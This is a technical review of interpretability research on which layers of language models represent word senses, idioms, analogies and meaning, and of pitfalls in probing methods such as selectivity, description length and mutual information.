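"Cap" means one thing in "cap the rents" and another in "wear a cap". *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of which layers of decoder models separate such senses. In one, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether vectors from Llama-2, a 2023 model, show if a word shared by two sentences has the same meaning in both. They corrected for the tendency of all vectors in a layer to point in similar directions, then compared the word's two vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match. The comparison worked best around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In encoder models, by contrast, later layers are usually more informative about word meaning.

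This result shows that word sense, a semantic feature, is most readable in the first quarter of the network. A likely reason for the difference from encoders is that a decoder's late layers are used to predict the next word, which leaves less of the vector for the meaning of the current one.

Scott and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall in three other decoders: GPT-2-Small, which is older than Llama-2, and the newer Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and had moved back together by the last ones, but the models' next-word predictions kept diverging. This is possible because cosine similarity compares whole vectors. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, but an output score that depends only on the second number can be positive for one and negative for the other. Scott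 and colleagues also used patching and removed whole layers, so their study tests whether the models use the distinction between senses as well as whether the vectors separate.

Models of the same size can have very different layer profiles. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with about a billion weights, on 20 ordinary sentences such as "the dog is outside" and 20 idiomatic ones such as "bite the bullet". A probe classified each sentence as ordinary or idiomatic using the average of the sentence's token vectors. In Llama, the probe's accuracy peaked at 0.975 at layers 12 to 16. In Gemma, it peaked at 0.85 at layer 0 and fell to near chance at the last layer.

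The Gemma result probably provides little evidence about idiomatic meaning. At layer 0 no token has received information from any other, so the average depends only on which words the sentence contains. A probe that succeeds there must be using differences in vocabulary. The two best scores also differ by only five of the 40 sentences (39 correct versus 34).

The decline in Gemma's deeper layers may partly reflect the method. The probe received only 15 of the 1,152 numbers in each vector, chosen because they varied most, and these may not be the ones that separate idioms from other sentences. The distance between the average vectors of the two groups, another measure of separation, peaked in Gemma at layer 25, just before the output. The study shows that models of the same size can have different profiles, but it is too small to establish where either model represents idioms.

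### From single objects to analogies

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested whether deeper layers represent more abstract features, using single objects, then pairs of objects, then analogies between pairs. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. For each layer, Bogdan trained a linear classifier on the activations, or a linear regression when the labels were ratings, and scored it on held-out examples.

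| What the probe had to predict | Example text | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object has a feature, such as being edible | "An apple" | 2 to 7 |
| How likely an object is to be found in a scene | "In a farm, a tractor" | 11 |
| Whether two objects are related | "A church and organ" | Close to 11 |
| Whether an animal eats a food | "A leaf and a deer" | 10 |
| Whether an analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10 to 15 |

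Participants in earlier studies provided the labels for objects and scenes. In one study, they listed features of objects, and Bogdan used 300 of those objects and 20 of the most common features. In others, they rated 342 object-scene pairs and judged how closely related the words in 60 pairs were.

The food test has a particularly good control. Bogdan trained the probe on plant-eating animals and tested it on meat-eating ones, or the other way round. A leaf is food for a deer but not for a lion, so a probe that had only learned to recognise leaves would fail on the second group. To succeed, the probe has to use something in the activations that reflects whether the animal eats that food.

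For the analogies, Bogdan took 50 examples generated with chatbots and made invalid versions by swapping words. The harder versions swapped only the last two, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Each half is still a sensible pair, and the mistake appears only if we compare the halves. The valid and invalid texts contain the same words, so vocabulary alone cannot separate them.

Pairs clearly peak later than single objects, at least in this model. The gap between pairs and analogies is much smaller. When Bogdan tested both on the same texts, pairs peaked around layer 10 and analogies only slightly later.

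All of these results concern where a feature is easiest to read. A probe's success with analogies doesn't mean the model can apply what the probe finds. *When Models Know More Than They Say* compared probes with models' answers to prompts and found that prompting did not always elicit information about complex analogies.

Bogdan's tests of grammar provide little support for the claim that syntax comes before meaning. Past, present and future tense were most distinct at layers 3 to 5, and grammatical errors such as "I are" were most distinct at layers 3 and 4. However, the difference between simple and perfect forms ("raised" and "has raised") became easier to read until layer 14 and then levelled off. Bogdan mentions these results only in a footnote and calls them inconclusive. If they come from the 28-layer model, like most of the paper's tests, even the early peaks are in the same range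 of layers as the peak for object features.

### Distance without abstraction

In another experiment, Bogdan added the same filler after each short text, about 100 words that had nothing to do with the objects. The probe now received the activations for the filler's last word, "explore", and had to predict the same labels as before, such as whether the two objects in the first sentence were related.

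Accuracy was still well above chance, but the best layers were deeper. Filler placed before the target text made almost no difference. The relation between a church and an organ doesn't become more abstract because 100 words follow it, so the shift must have another cause. The obvious one is distance, since attention has to carry the information from the start of the text to the end. In 2018, Peters and colleagues had already used distance to explain why coreference peaked in later layers.

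Bogdan concludes that deep layers can compress earlier text broadly without necessarily forming abstractions from it. So when a study probes the last token of a long text, probe accuracy for even a simple property may peak in a late layer because the evidence for that property lies far back in the text.

### Two peaks in an 80-layer model

Bogdan repeated several of the tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and extra training to follow instructions. This larger model did about as well as the small one on the easier tests and better on the harder ones, such as matching animals to food. But in all four tests of pairs and analogies, accuracy peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. The two peaks were clearer in what the attention and feed-forward blocks added to the residual stream than in the stream itself.

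A simple order from concrete to abstract would give each feature one peak. Bogdan offers two speculative explanations for finding more than one. The model may have two hierarchies, one that works up to the meaning of a sentence or fragment and another that builds on it to represent the wider context. Or it may first work out a relation locally and later update it with information from the rest of the text. The tests with filler give some support to a role for wider context, because information about the distant sentence became more readable as the first peak faded and was strongest in the stream around layer 35.

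The small model never showed two peaks, so Bogdan attributes them to scale. The evidence does not establish this, because the models differ in training as well as size, and only the larger one was an instruction-following version. Testing instruction-following versions of both would be a fairer comparison. The four tests also used similar short texts on a single large model, so they do not show that two peaks are typical of 80-layer models.

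From about layer 40 to layer 70, accuracy on the attention blocks' outputs progressed even less smoothly, rising and falling from one layer to the next. The layers with high and low accuracy were largely the same across tests. In the second half of the network, the layer-to-layer changes in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.31 between tests, compared with 0.06 in the small model. Moving a measurement by a single layer can therefore change the result considerably, at least for attention outputs.

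Another result from the same large model conflicts with a simple order. Okamoto and Sarti's probe for a speaker's expertise performed best at layer 8, before either of Bogdan's peaks. Expertise seems more abstract than whether a church goes with an organ, but a speaker's vocabulary may make it detectable in early layers.

### Layer number or relative depth

We can use the results from the Llama family to compare two ways of matching layers between models. If a feature needs a fixed number of processing steps, it should peak at about the same layer number in every model. If models instead spread the same sequence of steps across all their layers, the feature should peak at about the same relative depth.

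| Feature | Model | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | Llama-2, 32 layers | 6–8 | 0.19–0.25 |
| Object features | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Relations between two objects | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Analogies | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Relations and analogies, first peak | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 layers | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
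| Relations and analogies, second peak | Llama-3.3-70B, 80 layers | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

Neither layer number nor relative depth fits all of Bogdan's results. The large model's first peak is close to the small model's single peak in layer number, but its second peak comes much later. The second peak matches the small model's well in relative depth, while the first is much earlier.

Relative depth is still the better default for comparing models of different sizes. Every decoder makes its prediction from the last layer's output, so layer 28 has a different role in a 28-layer model than in an 80-layer model. But a study should also report layer numbers, because some early steps, such as joining the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split, may take a similar number of layers in any model.

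Neither scale removes differences that come from training. De Vries and colleagues found that the same tasks peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in a Dutch model with the same number of layers. Skean and colleagues (2025) compared several architectures and found that the training objective determined whether the most useful representations were concentrated in the middle layers or spread more evenly. Assuming that a new model shares an older one's layer profile is therefore risky, even if the two are the same size. None of the models in these studies dates from 2026.

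## Does surface information give way to meaning as depth grows?

Surface information weakens with depth, but meaning does not simply replace it. In deep layers, sentences that share words still have vectors more similar than their meanings warrant. Word identity fades in the middle of the network and then partly returns, and in some tests the middle layers represent both word form and meaning poorly. Other studies find the best representations in those same layers, though they may have measured different things.

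### Shared words and shared meaning

A probe can succeed on a weak signal, so distances between vectors are a better guide to whether abstract content comes to dominate with depth. If meaning dominates a layer, the vectors for two sentences with the same meaning should be closer together there than the vectors for two sentences that only share words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this layer by layer in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*.

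Their test uses triplets of sentences. In one, the anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." The paraphrase, "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon," says the same thing in different wording. The distractor, "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake," reuses the anchor's words but changes the meaning.

At each layer, they turned every sentence into one vector, using either the mean of its token vectors or the last one, and scaled it to length 1. A layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor $a$ and the paraphrase $p$ are closer to each other than either is to the distractor $d$. The success rate of layer $\ell$ over a set of triplets $D$ is

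$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(a,p,d) \in D} \mathbb{I}\left[\, d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,d),\ d_\ell(p,d)\} \,\right]$$

Here $d_\ell(x,y)$ is the distance between two sentence vectors, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For vectors of length 1, the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, where cos is their cosine similarity. Suppose the spoon triplet has these similarities at one layer: 0.92 for anchor and paraphrase, 0.95 for anchor and distractor, and 0.90 for paraphrase and distractor. The distances are then 0.40, 0.32 and 0.45. The layer fails because the anchor is closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. If a later layer has similarities of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90, the distances are 0.28, 0.40 and 0.45, and that layer succeeds. A layer that put the three distances in random order would succeed a third of the time.

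Rizwan and colleagues used 125,000 triplets built from CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts. They also used 4,752 examples from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions that includes the spoon sentences. They tested the base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

Errors caused by shared words became less common in the later layers but never disappeared. The base and instruction-following versions performed almost identically up to about mid-depth. After that, the instruction-following versions improved faster, so the extra training seems to have changed mainly the later layers. On the captions, failures remained common even near the final layer.

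The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. They did much worse on captions where only an attribute or relation changed, such as "open" pizza boxes becoming "closed" ones. Training a model to compare meanings therefore reduces the influence of shared words without removing it.

The test shows that exact meaning doesn't dominate the vectors, but it can't fully separate the influence of wording from that of topic. A caption about people near open pizza boxes and one about people near closed pizza boxes share most of their meaning as well as most of their words. A layer that represented the general scene very well but its details badly would also fail, so these failures don't prove that the vectors represent words instead of meaning.

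An experiment on editing facts better separates the effects of wording and meaning. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the weights of Llama-3-8B, each meant to change one fact, and then tested the model on prompts about other facts. They wrote each prompt in two ways, one close to the wording of the edit and one far from it. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of the others. Since both versions were about the same fact, the seven-point difference must come from the wording. The effect is modest, but it appears in the model's output as well as in distances between vectors.

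### Word identity fades and partly returns

To find out where word form is readable, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token from its own vector. Each probe transformed the vector and compared the result with the model's table of input vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around mid-depth. Performance partly recovered in later layers, then declined again near the end.

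This result qualifies Li and Subramani's finding that dictionary forms became less readable with depth, because a general decline can hide a partial recovery. The two probes also had different targets, since theirs predicted dictionary forms and this one predicted tokens. For example, "raise" and "raised" are different tokens with the same dictionary form.

If meaning replaced word form, the layers where word form is hardest to read should represent meaning well. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large collection of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose from the early layers, fell in the middle, and recovered near the top. The best scores generally came from the last few layers, though often not from the final one.

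At relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.6, both word form and meaning were hard to recover. Rizwan and colleagues interpret this as a transition where the model suppresses surface form before it has fully organised the meaning. But the pattern did not hold for every task. Scores for reranking, which means sorting search results by relevance, stayed nearly flat, and scores for clustering rose unevenly with depth.

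They also tested word senses in two versions of Gemma. A probe chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in a labelled corpus, and its accuracy again fell in the middle layers before partly recovering. Scott and colleagues found a word's senses furthest apart in the middle layers of three other decoders. These results seem to conflict but could both hold, because the 1,000 senses cover many different words and the probe has to recognise the word as well as its sense. If word identity is hard to read in the middle layers, accuracy can fall there even when the senses of a word such as "cap" are clearly separated.

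### Compression in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer as a text representation on 32 MTEB tasks. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

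Their explanation relies on entropy, which here measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. To calculate it, stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and find the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, which say how much of the total squared length lies along each of the main directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

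The entropy is 1.39 if four directions have equal shares of 0.25, but 0.17 if one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 in the even case and about 1.2 in the uneven one.

Skean and colleagues call the result prompt entropy when the rows are the token vectors of one text. Prompt entropy falls sharply in Pythia's middle layers and then rises again. It stays high throughout BERT and changes less in Mamba than in Pythia. The dip deepens during training and is deeper in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues argue that decoders compress their input in their middle layers, which removes unimportant detail while keeping what later tasks need.

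The evidence that compression causes the good results is fairly weak. Entropy and task scores were strongly related across the layers of Pythia-410M, but the relationship was mainly measured with distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and so doesn't show whether low entropy goes with better or worse scores. The researchers' own theory also connects higher entropy to vectors that separate texts better, so they have to argue that the middle layers balance compression with separation.

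Low entropy can also have a much simpler cause. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the dip to the marker that opens a text, whose vector becomes extremely long in the middle layers. Suppose that ten tokens have vectors at right angles to one another, each of length 1. Their effective number of directions is 10. If the first vector grows to length 100, it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length, and the effective number falls to about 1.01, even though the other nine vectors have not changed. The paper proves that such large values necessarily reduce entropy, and it reports that the large values and the low entropy occur together in models with 410 million to 120 billion weights. Low entropy in a layer is therefore not good evidence that the model has formed abstractions there.

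### A high-dimensional phase

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used a different measure, intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent quantities needed to describe where a point lies within a set of data. For example, a set of points along a coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire bends through three dimensions, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each point.

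We can estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so the radius must grow by a factor of $2^{1/d}$ to enclose twice as many points. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues measured the ratio between the distances to each point's $2k$th and $k$th neighbours, then found the dimension that best fits these ratios.

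Researchers took the last token's vector from 20-token passages in five 32-layer decoders, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each vector had 4,096 numbers, but the vectors' intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension rose at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, an older model, it stayed high from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension stayed low when the words were in random order, and an untrained model had no peak, so the peak depends on the model having learned something about language.

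Results on SentEval tasks suggest what happens during this phase. Sentence length became harder to read from about the start of the peak. The words in the sentence became harder to read in the early layers and then easier after the peak, much as Rizwan found for token identity. Scores for detecting swapped neighbouring words, a replaced word and swapped clauses reached or came close to their best during the peak, then generally stayed level to the last layer. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments followed the same pattern.

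Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first completes an abstract analysis of the text during the high-dimensional phase. The three SentEval tasks all concern altered sentences, so they cover a narrow part of syntax and meaning, but the sentiment and toxicity results broaden the evidence. An earlier peak in dimensionality was also associated with better next-token prediction (rank correlation 0.65). This correlation comes from only five models on three collections of text, so one model with a late peak, such as OPT, could affect it considerably.

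Brain recordings give some independent evidence that these layers are important. Studies have repeatedly found that intermediate layers predict people's brain responses to language better than output layers do. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that how well a layer predicted these responses closely followed its intrinsic dimension. They also found that the first of their two phases, in which the model composes meaning, took up fewer layers as training continued.

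### A rescaled copy of the stream

Researchers can read a vector from several places within a layer, and the choice affects which depth looks best. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such places in every layer of nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using linear probes trained on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

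The best place to read from was usually the rescaled copy of the residual stream that goes into the feed-forward block. It scored highest at a relative depth of about 0.7 in Qwen3 and about 0.5 in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. At a fixed depth of 0.6, the copy beat the last layer's residual stream in every model, by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, averaging 2.4. Reading the stream itself at 0.6 improved on the last layer by only 0.5 points on average, and in one model it scored 1.1 points lower.

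The difference is surprising because the copy comes from the stream. A likely reason is that rescaling stops tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average over a text. For example, the average of (100, 0) and (0, 1) is (50, 0.5), which contains almost nothing of the second token. After rescaling each vector to length 1, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which reflects both tokens equally.

### Where the findings conflict

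The studies read different vectors, and this accounts for part of their disagreement about the middle layers.

| Study | Vector for each text | Result in the middle layers | Best relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizwan and colleagues | Usually the mean of the layer's output vectors | Scores dip on most kinds of task | Last few layers |
| Skean and colleagues | Each layer's output | Scores beat the last layer | Often near 0.5 |
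| Cheng and colleagues | Last token's vector in the stream | Scores reach a plateau | Level after the peak, which spans about 0.2 to 0.6 in most models |
| Odonnat and colleagues | Mean of rescaled vectors, without special tokens | Scores are highest | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The same layer can have both low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, while Cheng's intrinsic dimension compares the last tokens of thousands of texts. As a model processes an article about rents, the token vectors may become more alike because they all pick up the topic. Articles on different topics can still differ in more ways than they did in earlier layers.

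Skean's comparison with the last layer is also compatible with Rizwan's dip. For example, if a model scored 60 at half depth, 66 at a depth of 0.85 and 58 at the end, its middle layer would beat its last one and still be in a dip. The two studies differ on where the best layer usually lies, but they used different models and different selections of tasks, so both may be right about their own models.

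The classification results are harder to reconcile. Cheng's classifiers reached a plateau at depths where Rizwan's scores dipped, though both studies included a test of toxicity. The choice of vector may matter, because in Rizwan's own triplet test the dip appeared with averaged vectors, while scores for the last token stayed level or rose slowly, as Cheng's did.

Averaging alone can't explain the dip, because Odonnat and colleagues also averaged and found the best layers for Llama 3 and Gemma 3 inside Rizwan's weak region. But they left out special tokens, such as the opening marker with its extremely long vector, and got their best results from the rescaled copy, whereas Rizwan's formula averages all the tokens in a layer's output. One of Rizwan's embedding models is evidence that long vectors don't explain everything. It has a similar weak region, even though its tokens can attend to the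 whole text and its entropy stays roughly constant.

I think the conflict over meaning is partly real and partly a result of these choices. Repeating the triplets on the rescaled copy, without the opening marker, would be a good test of this. The finding about word form is more secure. Rizwan's probe was applied to one token at a time, so averaging cannot have caused its mid-depth decline, and Cheng found a similar decline and recovery with a different task.

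### Why the last layers lose abstract content

A decoder's last layers have to prepare its prediction. During training, the model is rewarded for giving a high score to the token that actually comes next. If $h$ is the final vector, $w_v$ is the output vector for token $v$, and $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to that token, then training pushes $h$ in the direction

$$w_y - \sum_v p_v w_v$$

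where $y$ is the correct next token. This pulls $h$ towards the correct token's output vector and away from the average of the tokens the model expected. Nothing in this formula directly rewards a summary of the text so far. An abstract feature has to survive only as far as it helps to predict the next token, or later ones through attention.

*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that two sentence beginnings with different meanings can end up with similar final vectors when the same word is likely to come next. For example, "The council backed rent control by a show of" and "The council rejected rent control by a show of" express opposite outcomes, but the next word in both is almost certainly "hands". The model may need the outcome again a sentence later, but it can retrieve it through attention from earlier tokens and layers, so the final vector at "of" needs to carry little information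 about it.

The loss of meaning in late layers can be confined to the last one. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compared layers of three decoders on sentence similarity and found that the last layer was consistently worse than the best one, while the second-to-last was usually best or nearly best. These tests used prompting methods, one of which, PromptEOL, prompts the model to express a sentence's meaning in one word. The next token is then a kind of summary, which probably helps the late layers keep the meaning, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

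The geometry of the activations also changes late in decoders. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, followed the main directions of variation through the layers of 31 models. The path turned most sharply at an average relative depth of 0.56 in encoder-based embedding models, 0.78 in ordinary decoders and 0.89 in embedding models built on decoders. This timing is consistent with a late change in what the layers do, but it doesn't show which features are gained or lost.

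Image models help test whether the training task is the reason middle layers do best. Skean and colleagues found that a transformer trained to predict the next patch of an image was best in its middle layers, like a language model, while four trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layer. But Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers sometimes did better even in models that don't predict the next patch, especially on images unlike the training data. When they trained an image model further on such images, its accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. The last layers therefore seem to specialise in whatever task the model was trained on, which for most language models is predicting the next token.

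The word "loss" can also be too strong, because abstract content often stays readable at the end of the network, even where the next token has more influence on how close two vectors are. In Cheng's tests, trained classifiers detected sentiment and toxicity about as well from the last layers as from the middle ones. In Odonnat's, the rescaled copy at a depth of 0.6 beat the last layer by only a few points.

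## What can distort a layer-by-layer probing result?

The choice of vector explains part of the disagreement about the middle layers. A layer profile and its peak can also change with the probe, the context in which the model sees a word, and any other differences between texts with different labels.

### Probes that memorise words

A probe can score well because the probe has learned the task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb". The probe then tags "walk" correctly in most sentences, even if the vector contains nothing that verbs in general share.

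*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this effect, along with selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones. In its version, each word kept the same random tag throughout, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition and "rents" as an adverb.

They tested several probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer, using 45 tags. The figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

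| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity helped mainly with memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made the probe much more selective. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time but did not reliably improve selectivity.

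Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, because a word's random tag never changes, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model to produce the tag, and it reached 74.48% on random tags. That score made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone.

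*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline check. Selectivity works well as a warning that a probe is too powerful, but Hewitt and Liang's own comparison suggests that it is much less suitable for ranking layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% and 96.6%), but it was more selective at layer 2 (31.4 points, compared with 26.0) because accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, so a probe there can rely on it more. Layer 2 would then be more selective because word identity is harder to read there, the same problem as with Li and Subramani's rising selectivity for inflection.

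### Counting the effort as well as the score

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels from the vectors. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If the probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit if $p$ is 0.5, as in a guess between two labels, and about 0.15 bits if $p$ is 0.9.

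Bob also needs the probe. In one version of the method, the online code, Alice sends a few labels at full price and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses its predictions to send the next batch more cheaply, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, $t_1$ labels in the first batch and $S$ batches in all, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in batch } i+1)$$

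where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ batches.

Encoding the tense of eight verbs, each either past or present, takes 8 bits without a probe. At layer A, the first two labels take 2 bits. The probe trained on them gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, so the next two take 0.30 bits together. After retraining on all four, the probability rises to 0.95, and the last four labels take another 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.6. At layer B, the probe is still at chance after two labels, so the next two take 2 bits. It then matches the probe at layer A on the last four, for a total of 4.3 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the description length is greater at layer B because the probe there needed more examples.

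On ELMo's layer 0, which holds word vectors without context, a large non-linear probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Accuracy alone therefore misranks the two, while description length ranks them correctly, at 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. A second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results. Description length was also much more stable when Voita and Titov changed the probe's random starting point. Accuracy was sometimes higher on layer 1 (97.48% against 97.31%) and sometimes on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.38%), but the layers' description lengths stayed clearly apart. GridLoc's top layers also varied between seeds, so a profile from a single seed is weak evidence for an exact peak.

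However, a short description can still come from easy access to word identity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the probe the word vector as well as the layer's vector. If $B$ is the word vector and $\phi$ is the layer's vector, they measure

$$\text{Score}([B;\phi]) - \text{Score}([B;0])$$

where the second probe gets zeros in place of the layer. Suppose the word alone is enough to tag 90 words out of 100, and that a layer records only the tags of the ten ambiguous words. A probe on that layer alone might get 40 right, which looks 50 worse than the word vectors. A probe that sees both gets all 100, so the layer adds 10.

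The table below gives the results of the different measures for ELMo and parts of speech. The last two rows use a different collection of texts, and "bits" in those rows means the reduction in uncertainty per word.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 points | 31.4 points |
| Description length (lower is better) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits |
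| Gain compared with word vectors | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Gain when the probe also sees word vectors | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits |

Layer 1 is probably slightly better, since only selectivity favours layer 2. But most of its lead in the fourth row disappears in the fifth, so that lead came largely from word identity. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect in RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder much like BERT. By the usual measure, part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. When the probe was also given the word vectors, the information that context adds persisted into much deeper layers. A late decline in a grammatical feature can therefore be a decline in word identity. The profiles for named entities and sentiment, which are more abstract, did not change when the word vectors were added, so they do not seem to have this problem.

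### The same information at every depth

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect probe. They define what a probe should measure as mutual information, the amount by which a vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a vector that determines which it is provides 1 bit of information.

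BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ by a fixed procedure. No such procedure can add information about the label $T$ (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so $I(T;S) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, because the vectors consist of real numbers and an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. Under this assumption, another fixed procedure could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the inequality also holds in the other direction. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

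This reasoning applies beyond BERT and syntax. If different texts produce different vectors at every layer, then every layer of a model contains the same information about a text's argument or ideology as the text itself, and a plot of mutual information by layer would be a flat line. The reasoning also contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. An imperfect probe can only underestimate mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between reading a representation and learning the task a "false dichotomy".

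Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how hard mutual information is to measure. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in 11 languages. In theory BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because its vector for a word in context also identifies the word. But in six languages the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish, which they attribute to limited training data. So even a powerful probe's results depend on how easily it can find the information, and they recommend that future work properly define this ease of extraction.

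Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document and its decrypted version contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. Hewitt and colleagues instead measure usable information, which replaces $H(T \mid R)$ with the lowest uncertainty that any probe in a chosen family, such as linear probes, can reach. Processing can increase usable information even though it cannot increase mutual information.

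For example, a text's stance on rent control might depend on two numbers in a vector. The first is 1 if the text praises someone and −1 if it criticises them, and the second is 1 if that person is a landlord and −1 if they are a tenant. Assume that a text favours rent control if it praises tenants or criticises landlords, so that the two numbers have opposite signs. No weighted sum of the two numbers with a cut-off classifies all four combinations correctly. If a later block multiplies the numbers and writes the product into a third position, a linear probe can read the stance perfectly. The block has added no information, but it has combined a judgement with its target, which is a reasonable meaning for "more abstract".

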